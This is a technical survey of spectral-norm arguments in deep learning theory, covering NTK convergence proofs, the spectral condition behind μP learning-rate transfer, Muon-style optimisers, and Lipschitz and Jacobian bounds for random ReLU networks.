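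Most of the argument survives, because it is deterministic once the initial norms are under control. The important loss concerns the largest coordinate. Among n output weights with a finite fourth moment, the largest is small compared with n^(1/4), so after division by √n it is small compared with n^(−1/4). That still tends to zero, which suggests that the kernel becomes constant more slowly. (For earlier layers, a full proof would also have to handle the dependence between the weights and the gradients that pass through them.)

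The difference is too small to notice at ordinary widths. If weights have the tail t⁻⁵ and are rescaled to variance 1, then on average one of 4,096 weights exceeds 4.1, compared with 3.7 for normal weights. Among a million weights, the thresholds are 12.3 and 4.9.

If the weights have the tail t⁻³, their fourth moment is infinite and the proof fails at its first step, because the normalised norm of each matrix between hidden layers grows like n^(1/6). With L hidden layers, K then grows at least like n^((L−1)/6). The bound on the kernel's change contains K³/√n, which does not shrink as n grows if L is 2 or more. Such networks may still become linear for some other reason.

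The normal distribution also makes it possible to calculate explicit probabilities. Liu and colleagues bound the spectral norm of each initial matrix by 3√n, and this bound fails with probability at most 2exp(−n/2), which is about 10⁻²²² at width 1,024. The Bai-Yin theorem gives no such probability, but none is needed to prove a result for "all sufficiently large widths", and Lee and colleagues also leave part of their width requirement unspecified.

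If the random matrix connects a fixed number of inputs d to n hidden units, the fourth moment of its entries is enough to bound its norm with an explicit probability. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses the fact that the sum of d squared entries of variance 1 has mean d and variance at most d times the fourth moment μ₄. Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the squared Frobenius norm by 2nd, except with probability at most μ₄/(nd). This bound is useless between two hidden layers, because the Frobenius norm is far too large.

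### The constants multiply with depth

Both proofs multiply one norm bound per layer, which is harmless as n grows with the depth fixed, but makes the required widths enormous. In the proof by Lee and colleagues, with σ = 1, each extra hidden layer multiplies K by at least 3. One of their conditions on the width is

n ≥ (18K³R₀/λ²)²,

which grows like K⁶. With R₀ and λ fixed, each extra layer therefore multiplies the required width by at least 3⁶ = 729. Replacing 3 by the limiting value of 2 reduces this to 64.

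The Hessian bound has the same weakness. Its leading constant is L(L²q²ᴸ + Lqᴸ + 1), where L is the number of hidden layers and q bounds the factor by which one layer can stretch a change in its input. For q = 3 and L = 5, this is about 7.4 million. Even if every other constant were 1, the bound would fall below 1 only at widths n above 5 × 10¹³, because it shrinks as 1/√n.

Lee and colleagues found close agreement with the linearised network at a width of only 2,048, in a ReLU network with five hidden layers trained on 256 images. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, but that can't explain such a large gap between this width and the one the theorem requires. The proof allows for every layer stretching its input by the largest possible factor, while a signal passing through independent random layers is normally stretched by a factor much closer to the typical one.

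Depth is also a real limitation, not only a defect of the proof. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (Bowman and Montúfar, 2022) describes constant depth as essential for the kernel to converge.

### How later proofs reuse the argument

Bowman and Montúfar use the Hessian bound for fully connected, convolutional and residual layers. They compare a finite network with ideal kernel training on unlimited data, and measure the error over all inputs, not just the training examples. A width of order T⁴/ε² and a number of examples of order T²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, are enough to keep the squared error within a tolerance set by ε up to training time T. The width need not grow as a high power of the number of examples. Within this time, the network learns the kernel's leading eigenfunctions first, whatever the target function.

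*Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) follows the earlier lemma even more closely, for networks that multiply the outputs of several layers together. Its proof cites the same inequality for Gaussian matrices, then shows that the Jacobian is bounded and Lipschitz.

Kim and Yang (2024), in *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network*, extend the result to training that penalises the output's sensitivity to its input, a way of making networks more robust to noise. Their kernel includes the parameter gradients of both the output and its derivatives with respect to each input coordinate. The gradients of these derivatives involve an extra derivative of φ, so Kim and Yang also assume that φ″ is Lipschitz. The kernel then stays within any chosen distance of its limit throughout training if the network is wide enough.

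The layer-by-layer argument does not extend to every architecture. Zhu, Liu and Belkin (2022), in *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture*, allow any pattern of connections without loops and define width as the smallest number of inputs to any unit beyond the first layer. Some units may have far more inputs than others, and the earlier estimates become useless because they grow with the largest number of inputs. The new proof writes the Hessian as a sum of fixed matrices with random normal coefficients and applies a tail bound to the norm of that sum. The number of inputs to each unit cancels against its scaling factor, so the Hessian again vanishes as the width grows. The result still holds if some units are narrow, provided they are rare enough.

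Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly makes the argument more precise or applies it to new problems:

- *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) tracks individual weights in a network with one hidden layer and a bounded φ. Each output weight moves by at most order 1/√n, with explicit dependence on the training time, the initial error and the kernel's smallest eigenvalue.
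- *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling* (2025) uses an almost-sure bound on the norm of the weight matrix for a different purpose, to find the limiting distribution of the kernel's eigenvalues. The answer combines a Marchenko-Pastur law with a second distribution.
- *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) takes the Hessian bound of Liu and colleagues as a lemma, with the logarithm explicit: at width n the Hessian is at most a constant times (log n)ᶜ/√n, where c depends only on the architecture.

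In *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Hao Zhu (2026) wrote a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This version covers networks with two layers of weights, φ = tanh, fixed biases and initial weights arranged in pairs of opposite sign. Under explicit conditions on the width, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared training error at time t is at most ‖y‖²·exp(−λ₀t/2), where y is the vector of target values and λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel.

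Zhu also found that the proof depends on the choice of distance measure. If the only limit is that each parameter moves by at most a fixed amount, the relevant norm of the Hessian grows like the square root of the network's size instead of shrinking. In the one-layer example above, the Hessian has n diagonal entries of order 1/√n, so if all the weights move by 1 at once, the quadratic terms can add up to order √n. A limit on the Euclidean distance prevents this, which agrees with the earlier argument that small changes in individual weights don't explain the constant kernel.

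### A network that does not learn features

The main objection to this theory is that it describes networks whose hidden layers hardly learn anything. This follows from the lemma. Training changes a hidden layer's activation vector by at most order √n·‖θ − θ₀‖ in norm, and ‖θ − θ₀‖ is at most of order 1/√n. The norm of the change is therefore at most of order 1, so the root-mean-square change across the layer's n units is at most of order 1/√n. At infinite width, the hidden features stay as they were at random initialisation, and the output changes only because many tiny changes add up.

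Lee and colleagues cite Chizat and colleagues, who called this regime "lazy training" and argued that it may be too simple to describe realistic networks. They reply that the linearised model predicts the behaviour of several practical architectures well. They also accept that some layers of modern networks may operate far from this regime, and report that finite convolutional networks without pooling outperformed their infinite-width counterparts. The linearised model's agreement with trained networks on small datasets at small learning rates is weak evidence about networks whose performance depends on learned features.

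The theorems are still correct, though the objection limits where they apply. They prove that gradient descent can fit any labels on a fixed set of training examples even though the loss is not convex, and they predict the resulting function from the initial network. The first result doesn't require a constant kernel. Liu and colleagues show that a wide network with a non-linear output still converges geometrically if the slope of the output function stays away from zero, because the kernel only has to remain well-conditioned.

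The features stay frozen because of the scaling as well as the width. The proof uses weights of variance 1/n and a learning rate of order 1/n in every layer, which together keep the parameters within C/√n of their starting point. Other choices of initial weights and learning rates let the hidden features keep changing at any width, and the estimates above then no longer keep the parameters so close to where they started.

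## How does the bound set initial weights and learning rates when features must be learned?

In the kernel regime, the hidden features of a very wide network barely change from initialisation. A network that must learn features needs different initial weights and learning rates, and Yang and colleagues derive both from the spectral norm. They start by requiring that the output h of every hidden layer with m units has a length of order √m, and that a training step changes h by a vector whose length is also of order √m. A typical coordinate of h then has a size of order 1 and changes by an amount of order 1, whatever the width.

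A layer's fan-in is its number of inputs, n, and its fan-out is its number of outputs, m. The spectral condition of Yang and colleagues is that, in every layer,

‖W‖ and ‖ΔW‖ are both of order √(m/n),

where ΔW is the change that one training step makes to W. The square root converts between vectors of different sizes. An input whose coordinates are of order 1 has length √n, and the output should have length √m, so the layer has to stretch by √(m/n). In a square layer, both norms should simply stay constant as the width grows.

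The condition assumes that the coordinates of the network's input are of order 1, as they are for image data. A language model's input usually has a single 1 marking one vocabulary item and 0s elsewhere. Its Euclidean norm is therefore 1 whatever the vocabulary size, so 1 replaces √n in the condition for the first layer.

### The initial scale

If the initial entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then ‖W‖ is about σ(√n + √m). Setting this equal to √(m/n) gives

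σ = √(m/n) / (√n + √m).

Only the order of magnitude matters, so we can drop the smaller of the two square roots in the denominator, which changes the result by a factor of at most 2.

- In a layer that goes from narrow to wide (m ≥ n), the larger root is √m, and σ is of order 1/√n.
- In a layer that goes from wide to narrow (m < n), the larger root is √n, and σ is of order √m/n, which equals (1/√n)·√(m/n).

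A single formula covers both cases: σ should be of order (1/√n)·min(1, √(m/n)).

The usual variance of 1/n is therefore right for square and widening layers but wrong for a narrow last layer. With 1,000 inputs and 10 outputs, it gives a spectral norm of about 1.1, but the condition requires 0.1, so the standard deviation has to fall from 0.032 to about 0.003.

Expanding and contracting layers in the same network also need different values of σ. Suppose one layer expands 768 units to 3,072 and the next brings them back to 768. At equal σ, both matrices have a norm of about 83σ, but the condition requires a norm of 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The exact formula gives σ = 0.024 for the expanding layer and 0.006 for the contracting one.

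Yang and colleagues assume normally distributed weights here, but by the Bai-Yin theorem, the same formula for ‖W‖ holds in wide layers for any fixed distribution with a finite fourth moment. The rule therefore also applies to uniform weights.

### How much of its norm a layer uses

The kernel proofs needed only an upper bound on the activations, and ‖Wh‖ ≤ ‖W‖‖h‖ provides one. Feature learning also needs a lower bound, because features that shrink with width are as useless as features that explode. Getting a lower bound from the spectral norm requires showing that the layer stretches its actual input h by a factor comparable to ‖W‖.

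We can measure this with the alignment, ‖Wh‖/(‖W‖‖h‖), which is 1 if h points in the direction that W stretches most. A random matrix stretches an independent vector by about σ√m, so the alignment at initialisation is about

√m / (√n + √m).

The alignment is ½ for a square layer and larger for a widening one. Yang and colleagues therefore claim that whenever fan-out is at least fan-in, a random matrix stretches a typical feature vector by an amount comparable to the matrix's spectral norm. If the initial matrix is random semi-orthogonal, with all singular values equal to 1, the alignment in such layers is exactly 1.

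The claim fails for a narrow output layer. A layer with one output has a single weight row, w, so its output depends only on the component of h along w. With 4,096 inputs, an h independent of w is nearly perpendicular to it, and the alignment is about 1/65.

Training can change that, because it changes both w and h. If the entries of w have variance 1/n, the output starts at order 1, and full alignment would multiply it by about √n, or 64 at width 4,096. The spectral condition allows for this growth by giving the entries a standard deviation of order 1/n. The output then starts at order 1/√n and reaches order 1 once the last layer has aligned with its input.

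### Why updates need the same norm

Consider one step of gradient descent on a single example. If h is the layer's input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output Wh, the step with learning rate η is

ΔW = −η·ghᵀ.

This matrix has rank one. It sends every vector perpendicular to h to zero and multiplies the length of h by η‖g‖‖h‖, which is the matrix's spectral norm. The alignment between an update and the input that produced it is therefore exactly 1 for a layer of any shape.

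A rank-one update has much smaller entries than a random matrix with the same spectral norm. In a square layer of width n = 4,096 whose weights have variance 1/n, a typical weight is 1/64, or about 0.016. A rank-one update with spectral norm 1 also has Frobenius norm 1, spread over n² entries, so a typical entry is 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. The update changes a typical weight by less than 2% of its size, but the change in the layer's output can be as long as the input. Independent random changes of the same size would have a spectral norm of only 0.03.

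The weights of a wide network hardly change when measured entry by entry or in the Frobenius norm, but they change substantially in the spectral norm. Some earlier optimisers kept the Frobenius norm of each update proportional to that of the weights. In an n × n layer, the weights have a Frobenius norm of order √n, so this rule gives a low-rank update a spectral norm of order √n, when it should be of order 1.

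To see that the condition produces the right change in the features, write the change at one layer in terms of the change Δh in its input:

ΔW·h + W·Δh + ΔW·Δh.

If h and Δh both have length of order √n, the condition bounds each term by order √m. The first term reaches that order because its alignment is 1. As long as the other two terms don't cancel it, the layer's output changes by order √m, as required, and the same argument applies to the next layer. The conclusion still holds with a non-linear function φ if φ roughly preserves the length of the feature vector.

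Training averages the gradients of a batch of examples, and the average has a higher rank than the gradient of a single example. Yang and colleagues measured this effect in fully connected networks of width 300 on CIFAR-10 images. They used the stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, which can be as high as 300 at this width. The stable rank of the updates stayed below 10 even with large batches, and their alignment with the inputs did not fall much.

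### From norms to learning rates

The size of the update also depends on the gradient, so the learning rate has to compensate for how the gradient scales with width. A useful step should change the loss by order 1. For a rank-one update, the change in the loss is about ‖ΔW‖ times the norm of the gradient matrix. Since ‖ΔW‖ should be √(m/n), the gradient norm must be of order √(n/m). The learning rate is ‖ΔW‖ divided by the gradient norm, so η should be of order m/n, or fan-out divided by fan-in.

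For a network with fixed input and output sizes and hidden layers of width n, these rules for σ and η recover the maximal update parametrisation (μP). Earlier work derived μP using Tensor Programs, a much more involved method that tracks the distributions of features in the infinite-width limit. The table compares μP with the two parametrisations described earlier, leaving out constants. The NTK parametrisation's outside factor of 1/√n is expressed as an equivalent learning rate.

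| Quantity | First matrix | Between hidden layers | Last matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial standard deviation, μP | 1 | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Initial standard deviation, standard and NTK | 1 | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Learning rate, μP | n | 1 | 1/n |
| Learning rate, standard | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate, NTK | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |

The three behave differently because of the last matrix. In μP its entries are of order 1/n, so the gradient g that reaches a hidden layer has length of order 1/√n. Multiplying by ‖h‖, which is of order √n, gives a gradient matrix with norm of order 1, so a constant learning rate is right. If the last matrix instead has entries of order 1/√n, the norm of the gradient matrix is √n times larger. The NTK learning rate of 1/n then gives an update with norm of order 1/√n, which vanishes as the network widens. A constant learning rate gives an update with norm of order √n, which grows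 without limit.

Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on ReLU networks with three weight matrices, trained on 200 images of aeroplanes and cars to near-zero error, at widths from 16 to 4,096. They measured the relative change in the second hidden layer's features and the relative change, in spectral norm, of its weight matrix. Both stayed roughly constant across widths under μP and fell like 1/√n under the NTK parametrisation. The last layer's alignment started at order 1/√n in both cases, then grew to order 1 under μP but stayed at order 1/√n under the NTK parametrisation. Yang and colleagues also prove that training blows up if the norm of any weight matrix or update grows faster with width than the condition allows.

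The condition does not depend on the optimiser, so applying it to a particular optimiser only requires calculating how large its updates are. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. In its simplest form, this leaves only the sign of each entry. The signs of a rank-one matrix ghᵀ also form a rank-one matrix, with entries ±1 and norm √(mn). To make η√(mn) equal √(m/n), the learning rate η must be 1/n. This agrees with the rule Yi (2026) lists in *MuCon* for hidden matrices trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also steadily shrinks the weights (weight decay). *Extending μP* (2026) does the same kind of calculation for ADOPT, LAMB, Sophia, Shampoo and Muon, and shows learning rates that transfer between widths.

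### A fixed standard deviation of 0.02

If an engineer keeps the standard deviation of the initial weights at 0.02 while widening a model, the spectral norm of each square layer is about 2 × 0.02 × √n, where n is the width. The norm grows from about 1.1 at width 768 to about 4.4 at width 12,288.

Both norms are of order 1, so the condition doesn't distinguish between them. It does rule out a norm that keeps growing with width, because that makes training the wide model a different problem from training the narrow one. Each weight matrix scales the length of a fixed vector by half the matrix's norm, about 0.55 at the smaller width and 2.2 at the larger. Over ten layers, ignoring φ, the signal shrinks to about 0.3% of its original length in the narrow network and grows almost 2,900-fold in the wide one. Normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, can hide this difference.

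The larger width is 16 times the smaller, so keeping the norm at 1.1 requires a standard deviation of 0.02/√16 = 0.005. The learning rate for these layers stays the same under plain gradient descent and falls by a factor of 16 under Adam. The condition doesn't determine the best learning rate, so practitioners who use μP find the best rate for a small model, which takes less compute to train, and then convert it to a rate for the large one. This procedure is known as hyperparameter transfer.

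### Adding depth

The condition was derived for a fixed number of layers, but large models also become deeper as they grow. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, extend it to residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input:

h ← h + α·BAh.

Here A and B are the block's two weight matrices, L is the number of blocks, and α is a multiplier that must depend on L. We assume the width rules already give A and B norms of the right order.

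At initialisation the blocks are independent, so their contributions to h are nearly perpendicular and their squared lengths add. Contributions of relative size 1/√L would keep the total bounded. Training, however, pushes all the blocks towards the same goal, so the effects of their updates add directly. Each block's update must therefore change h by only about 1/L to keep the total bounded.

Changing both matrices in a block produces three terms: α·ΔB·A, α·B·ΔA and α·ΔB·ΔA. Zheng and colleagues require each to be of order 1/L, the largest that stability allows. If α = 1/√L, the first two terms limit ΔA and ΔB to order 1/√L. The third term is then of order L^(−3/2) in each block and sums to only 1/√L over all L blocks, or 1/16 at depth 256. With α = 1/L, both matrices can change by an amount comparable to their own norms, and all three terms contribute at every depth. Earlier theories could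 recommend 1/√L because they were based on blocks with only one matrix, where the third term doesn't exist, whereas transformer blocks contain several matrices.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on transformers modelled on GPT-2, with widths from 256 to 4,096 and depths from 4 to 256. They measured feature sizes over the first ten training steps, then searched for the best learning rate in runs of 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With α = 1/L, feature sizes stayed stable and the best learning rate barely changed as width and depth grew. With α = 1/√L, the best learning rate shifted as depth increased.

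The comparison with standard scaling was less clear-cut. With the main optimiser, the best learning rate under standard scaling also transferred reasonably well across the depths tested. Without normalisation layers, training became unstable under standard scaling but not under the 1/L rule. With the Sophia optimiser, standard scaling reached a lower loss when each model was tuned separately, so a rule that keeps the best learning rate the same across depths does not necessarily give the best model.

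In *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers*, Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) reach a similar rule for the Scion optimiser. They allow any multiplier L^(−α) with α between ½ and 1, provided that the learning rate inside the blocks scales as L^(α−1). Their bound on the squared length of the signal is proportional to (1 + L^(−2α))ᴸ. As L grows, this factor tends to e ≈ 2.7 if α = ½ and to 1 if α = 1. Without a multiplier, it is 2ᴸ. They found that learning rates transferred across depth in a language model, an image transformer and an image network without attention. They favour α = 1 because it preserves full feature learning as depth grows.

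### Keeping the condition during training with Muon

Gradient descent and Adam meet the update half of the condition only if the gradients scale as predicted. Muon, an optimiser that Kimi and DeepSeek models have used, controls the norm of each update directly. It keeps a running average of the gradient matrix, with singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, and replaces it with UVᵀ. This sets every non-zero singular value to 1, so the update has a spectral norm of exactly η, up to numerical error. An extra factor of √(m/n) makes it satisfy the condition in a layer of any shape, with no further adjustment for width. (Yi proposes a gentler variant that only cuts singular values above a threshold down to the threshold.)

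Implementation details can undo this. A widely used version of Muon multiplies the update by 0.2√max(m, n) so that its entries match the typical size of Adam's. In a square layer, this makes the update's spectral norm grow like √n. Zheng and colleagues therefore divide the learning rate by √n, so the rate at width 4,096 is a quarter of the rate at width 256.

Muon limits how much each step can add to ‖W‖, but not ‖W‖ itself. Each step can add up to η√(m/n), so a thousand steps at η = 0.01 could add ten times the target norm. *Muown* (2026) cites evidence that the norm keeps growing under Muon without weight decay, and traces the growth to the rows of W getting longer. When the rows keep their initial lengths, the systematic growth disappears.

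The constrained form of Scion prevents the growth by replacing W at each step with the weighted average (1 − η)W − ηR·UVᵀ, where R is the largest norm allowed. If the old norm was at most R, then by the triangle inequality the new norm is at most (1 − η)R + ηR = R. The factor 1 − η acts as weight decay, so Pot and colleagues can treat suitably chosen weight decay as a norm constraint.

In *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead hold the norm at exactly R. If u and v are the singular vectors for the largest singular value of W, a small update Φ changes ‖W‖ at the rate uᵀΦv. Their optimiser computes the update of norm 1 that lowers the loss fastest while keeping this rate at zero, and it rescales W at every step to remove the remaining drift. In their tests, R = 2√(m/n) worked best. For a square layer, this equals the norm of a random matrix with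 entries of variance 1/n.

They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Muon reached AdamW's final loss in 12% fewer steps, and their method reached it in 19% fewer. But each of its steps took 7.67 seconds, compared with 6.88 for Muon and 6.73 for AdamW. On these figures, Muon needed about 10% less time than AdamW to reach that loss and the new method only about 8% less, so the extra constraint saved steps but not time. (The learning rate in this comparison was the best one for AdamW, which put both of the other methods at a disadvantage.)

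A version that needs less computation runs Muon and rescales W before each step, which took only 1% longer per step than Muon alone. Its average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 56.2%, compared with 56.4% for the full method, 55.3% for Muon and 54.8% for AdamW. Most of the gain seems to come from fixing ‖W‖ rather than from choosing the update more carefully. Across models from 70 million to 1.8 billion parameters, the best learning rate shifted under Muon but stayed the same under the full method.

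Zhao (2026), in *Towards a Principled Muon under μP*, tries to avoid the rescaling with an optimiser called Muon++. It removes from each update everything that involves u or v, so the largest singular value of W cannot change. The other singular values can still grow, but Zhao proves that none can overtake the largest if the norm of the step is at most the gap between the two largest singular values.

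That gap closes as the layer widens, because both singular values converge to the bulk edge when the weights have a finite fourth moment. Zhao considers the method safe without rescaling up to a width of about 4,096, and adds a rescaling step for wider layers. But in a freshly initialised square layer of width 4,096, the gap is only a few thousandths of the norm, while the best learning rate for Muon in Xie and colleagues' experiment was 0.01. The guarantee would therefore not cover the start of training unless the learning rate began much lower. Zhao expects the gap to widen later, as the weights become closer to low rank and the learning rate falls.

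### Where the scaling argument is only approximate

All these rules come from order-of-magnitude arguments, and their weakest assumption is about how updates align with inputs. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) found that μP's alignment assumptions hold only very briefly at the start of training. One reason is batch size. When an update averages B examples, the term from a given example is perfectly aligned with that example's input, but the other B − 1 terms interfere. If their inputs and gradients are uncorrelated, the relative size of the interference is about √(B/n), which is negligible only if B is much smaller than the fan-in n.

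Large language models, by contrast, are usually trained on large batches. Xie and colleagues, for example, used about four million tokens per batch. Early in training, the gradients of different examples are highly correlated, so the update still behaves like one from a small batch. As the correlation fades, the alignment comes to depend on width. According to Pot and colleagues, the same work showed that weight decay keeps Adam's changes to the features stable across widths for most of training, while μP acts more like a gradual warm-up of the learning rate.

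The learning rate needs a different exponent when alignment is weaker. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found that alignment fell between the values for independent and perfectly aligned vectors. It therefore scales the learning rate of hidden layers with width n as n^(−3/4) instead of Adam's usual 1/n. Increasing the width from 768 to 12,288 then divides the rate by 8 instead of 16.

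The assumption that updates have low rank can fail too. Some optimisers fix the typical size of an update's entries, and therefore its Frobenius norm. The spectral norm equals the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the stable rank. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that for several such optimisers the stable rank is of order 1 at the start of training but later grows with width. The updates therefore become too small in wide models, so the best learning rate increases with width. Dividing each update by its actual spectral norm largely removed the problem.

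The half of the condition that covers initial weights is better justified, because it uses the norm of a matrix with independent entries. Training gradually makes the entries dependent. Zhao models this by giving every pair of weights the same correlation ρ. If ρ is much smaller than 1/n, the norm is still about σ(√n + √m). If ρ is much larger than 1/n, the shared part of the weights dominates and the norm is of order σ√(ρmn), so σ would have to shrink faster than 1/√n to keep the norm bounded.

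Rigorous proofs exist in restricted cases. Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite-Width Limit of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, study μP in networks without φ, using the initial scales and learning rates in the table above. For two hidden layers, they prove that after any fixed number of training steps the network's output converges to that of an infinitely wide network trained by the same gradient descent. In the limit, a fixed matrix of zeros and ones replaces the random middle matrix. The proof computes moments, as the path-counting proof of the Marchenko-Pastur law does, so it also covers initial weights that aren't normally distributed. The paper describes the corresponding result for more layers without a detailed proof.

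A linear network can only compute a linear function of its input, so it does not learn features in the usual sense, although its training is still non-linear in the weights. For networks with a non-linear φ, earlier work on Tensor Programs describes the infinite-width limit after a finite number of steps, but the procedure is so complicated that the limit is hard to analyse beyond the first few steps. Chizat and colleagues left open whether that limit is a form of gradient descent, whether it has a continuous-time version, and whether it converges to a minimum of the loss.

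## What does a bound on one layer say about many layers, or one layer repeated for ever?

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest factor by which the network can magnify the distance between two inputs. If the slope of φ never exceeds 1 in absolute value, then

‖φ(Wx) − φ(Wy)‖ ≤ ‖Wx − Wy‖ ≤ ‖W‖·‖x − y‖,

so a single layer magnifies distances by at most ‖W‖. Applying this at every layer shows that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms.

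The kernel proofs multiplied norms in the same way, which is why they needed very large widths. The product is at least easy to calculate. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* that finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a given network is NP-hard. A fast general method for finding it is therefore unlikely to exist.

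### Why the product is too large

Take L square layers without φ, whose weights are independent and normal with variance 1/n. Each matrix has a norm near 2, so the product bound is 2ᴸ. The norm of the matrix W_L⋯W₁ tends instead to

√((L+1)^(L+1) / Lᴸ).

For L = 1 this is the single-layer value, 2. For L = 10 it is about 5.3, while the product bound is 1,024. For large L it is close to √(eL), so it grows like the square root of the depth instead of exponentially.

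The formula comes from the same kind of path count as the Marchenko-Pastur law. For one square layer, the k-th moment of the squared singular values is the k-th Catalan number. For L layers it is C((L+1)k, k)/(Lk + 1), and its k-th root tends to (L+1)^(L+1)/Lᴸ as k grows.

With two layers, the product bound is 4. An input would reach it only if it pointed in the direction that W₁ stretches most and W₁ mapped it to the direction that W₂ stretches most. But W₂ is independent of W₁, so in a wide network the image of that input is almost perpendicular to the direction W₂ stretches most. W₂ therefore stretches the image by its typical factor of about 1, and the total is only about 2. An input partly aligned with the most-stretched directions of both layers can grow more, but no input grows by a factor of more than 2.60. Over ten layers, the input that grows most does so by an average of 18% per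 layer, although each layer alone could double the length of some vector.

The product bound can be exact when the matrices are not independent. If W₂ is the transpose of W₁, then W₁ maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction W₂ stretches most, so the norm of W₂W₁ = W₁ᵀW₁ is ‖W₁‖², which is 4.

### Random ReLU networks

A ReLU network is linear on each region of inputs that activate the same units. If it has one output, its Lipschitz constant is its largest gradient norm over these regions.

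The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network can be larger than that of the linear network left when the ReLUs are removed. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1, but without the ReLUs the two terms cancel and the constant is 0. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) prove in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* that, for any chosen factor, even a random network with two inputs and three hidden units has a positive probability of exceeding its linear counterpart's constant by that factor.

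They study networks with d inputs, L hidden layers of width n and one output. The weights are normal, with variance 2/n before each hidden layer and variance 1 at the output. (He initialisation throughout would divide all the results below by a factor of order √d.) With one hidden layer, the Lipschitz constant is of order √d with high probability, whatever the biases. With more layers, it is at least √d/4 if the biases have symmetric distributions and n is at least a constant times dL². For n > d + 2, it is at most

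C·(3√2)ᴸ·√(d·log(en/(d+1))).

The product bound is much worse for wide networks because the vector of output weights has length about √n. With 100 inputs, increasing the width from 10,000 to a million multiplies the product bound by about 10, but it multiplies the bound of Geuchen and colleagues by only about 1.35.

The improvement comes from the output weights w being independent of all the earlier layers. Let y be the change in the last hidden layer that a unit change in the input produces. If y could depend on w, the output could change by √n·‖y‖. For a fixed y, the output changes by only about ‖y‖, and for the worst of K fixed vectors of that length, by about √(2 log K)·‖y‖. The possible vectors y lie in sets of dimension at most d, one for each pattern of active units. There are at most (en/(d+1))^(L(d+1)) patterns, so log K grows only logarithmically with the width.

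This argument replaces only the last factor in the product. Geuchen and colleagues still bound the length of y by multiplying the norms of the other matrices, so their upper bound remains exponential in depth.

Dirksen and colleagues, an overlapping team, later removed the exponential factor. For networks without biases, they prove upper and lower bounds that are both of order √(d·log(eL)). We can explain the logarithm by roughly counting the inputs whose gradients clearly differ. For two inputs on the unit sphere a small distance ε apart, about a fraction ε of the units in each layer are active for one input but not the other. These differences accumulate over L layers, so the gradients become clearly different once ε reaches about 1/L. The sphere has room for about Lᵈ inputs that far apart, and the logarithm of Lᵈ is d·log L.

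The depth factor √(log(eL)) is 1 for one hidden layer, 1.8 for ten and 2.4 for a hundred. However, the matching bounds require the width n to be at least of order dL⁶·log(eL). With 100 inputs and ten layers, dL⁶ alone is 10⁸, which is far more than the width of any ordinary network. For typical random biases, such as normal or uniform ones, the upper bound rises to order √d·(√L + √(log n)), which is still far from exponential in L.

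The choice of distance matters for adversarial images, where an attacker may change every pixel by a small amount ε. Such a change has length ε√d, and Dirksen and colleagues show that it can change the output by order ε·d·√(log(eL)). For an image of 3,072 numbers, this is about 55 times the effect of a change of length ε.

### The Jacobian at one input

The Lipschitz constant describes the worst input. At a given input, the matrix that matters is the Jacobian

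J = W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) ⋯ D₁ W₁ D₀,

where each W is n×n and each D is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of φ at that layer's units. For a ReLU these slopes are 1 for active units and 0 for the others. A small change in the signal moves forward through J, and gradients move backward through its transpose.

Backpropagation distorts the error signal if the singular values of J spread out widely as depth grows, but gives every layer a usable signal if they stay near 1. *Tensor Programs III* (Yang, 2020) cites a 10,000-layer network that researchers trained by choosing initial weights to keep these singular values near 1.

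Free probability gives a way to calculate the singular values of a product of large random matrices. The matrices are free of each other if, roughly speaking, the directions that one stretches have no systematic relation to those that another stretches. Each distribution of squared singular values has a function S(z), called its S-transform, and the S-transform for a product of free matrices is the product of their S-transforms.

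A square weight matrix with variance σ²/n has S(z) = 1/(σ²(1+z)). A diagonal matrix with half its entries equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0 has S(z) = (1+z)/(½+z). Multiplying these gives 1/(σ²(½+z)) for one ReLU layer, and L layers raise that to the power L. The upper edge of the squared singular values is then the smallest value, over all z > 0, of

((1+z)/z) · (σ²(½+z))ᴸ.

Replacing ½ by 1 removes the ReLUs. For σ = 1, the minimum is then at z = 1/L and gives the formula for linear layers. For ReLU layers, changing σ² from 2 to another value multiplies the edge by (σ²/2)ᴸ, so the signal vanishes or explodes exponentially unless σ² = 2, the variance He and colleagues chose. At σ² = 2, the largest singular value is close to √(2eL) for large L.

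The table uses variance 1/n for the linear layers and 2/n for the ReLU layers.

| Layers | Product bound, linear | Norm of the product | Product bound, ReLU | Norm of the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.60 | 8 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.34 | 32,768 | 7.38 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 16.5 | 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ | 23.3 |

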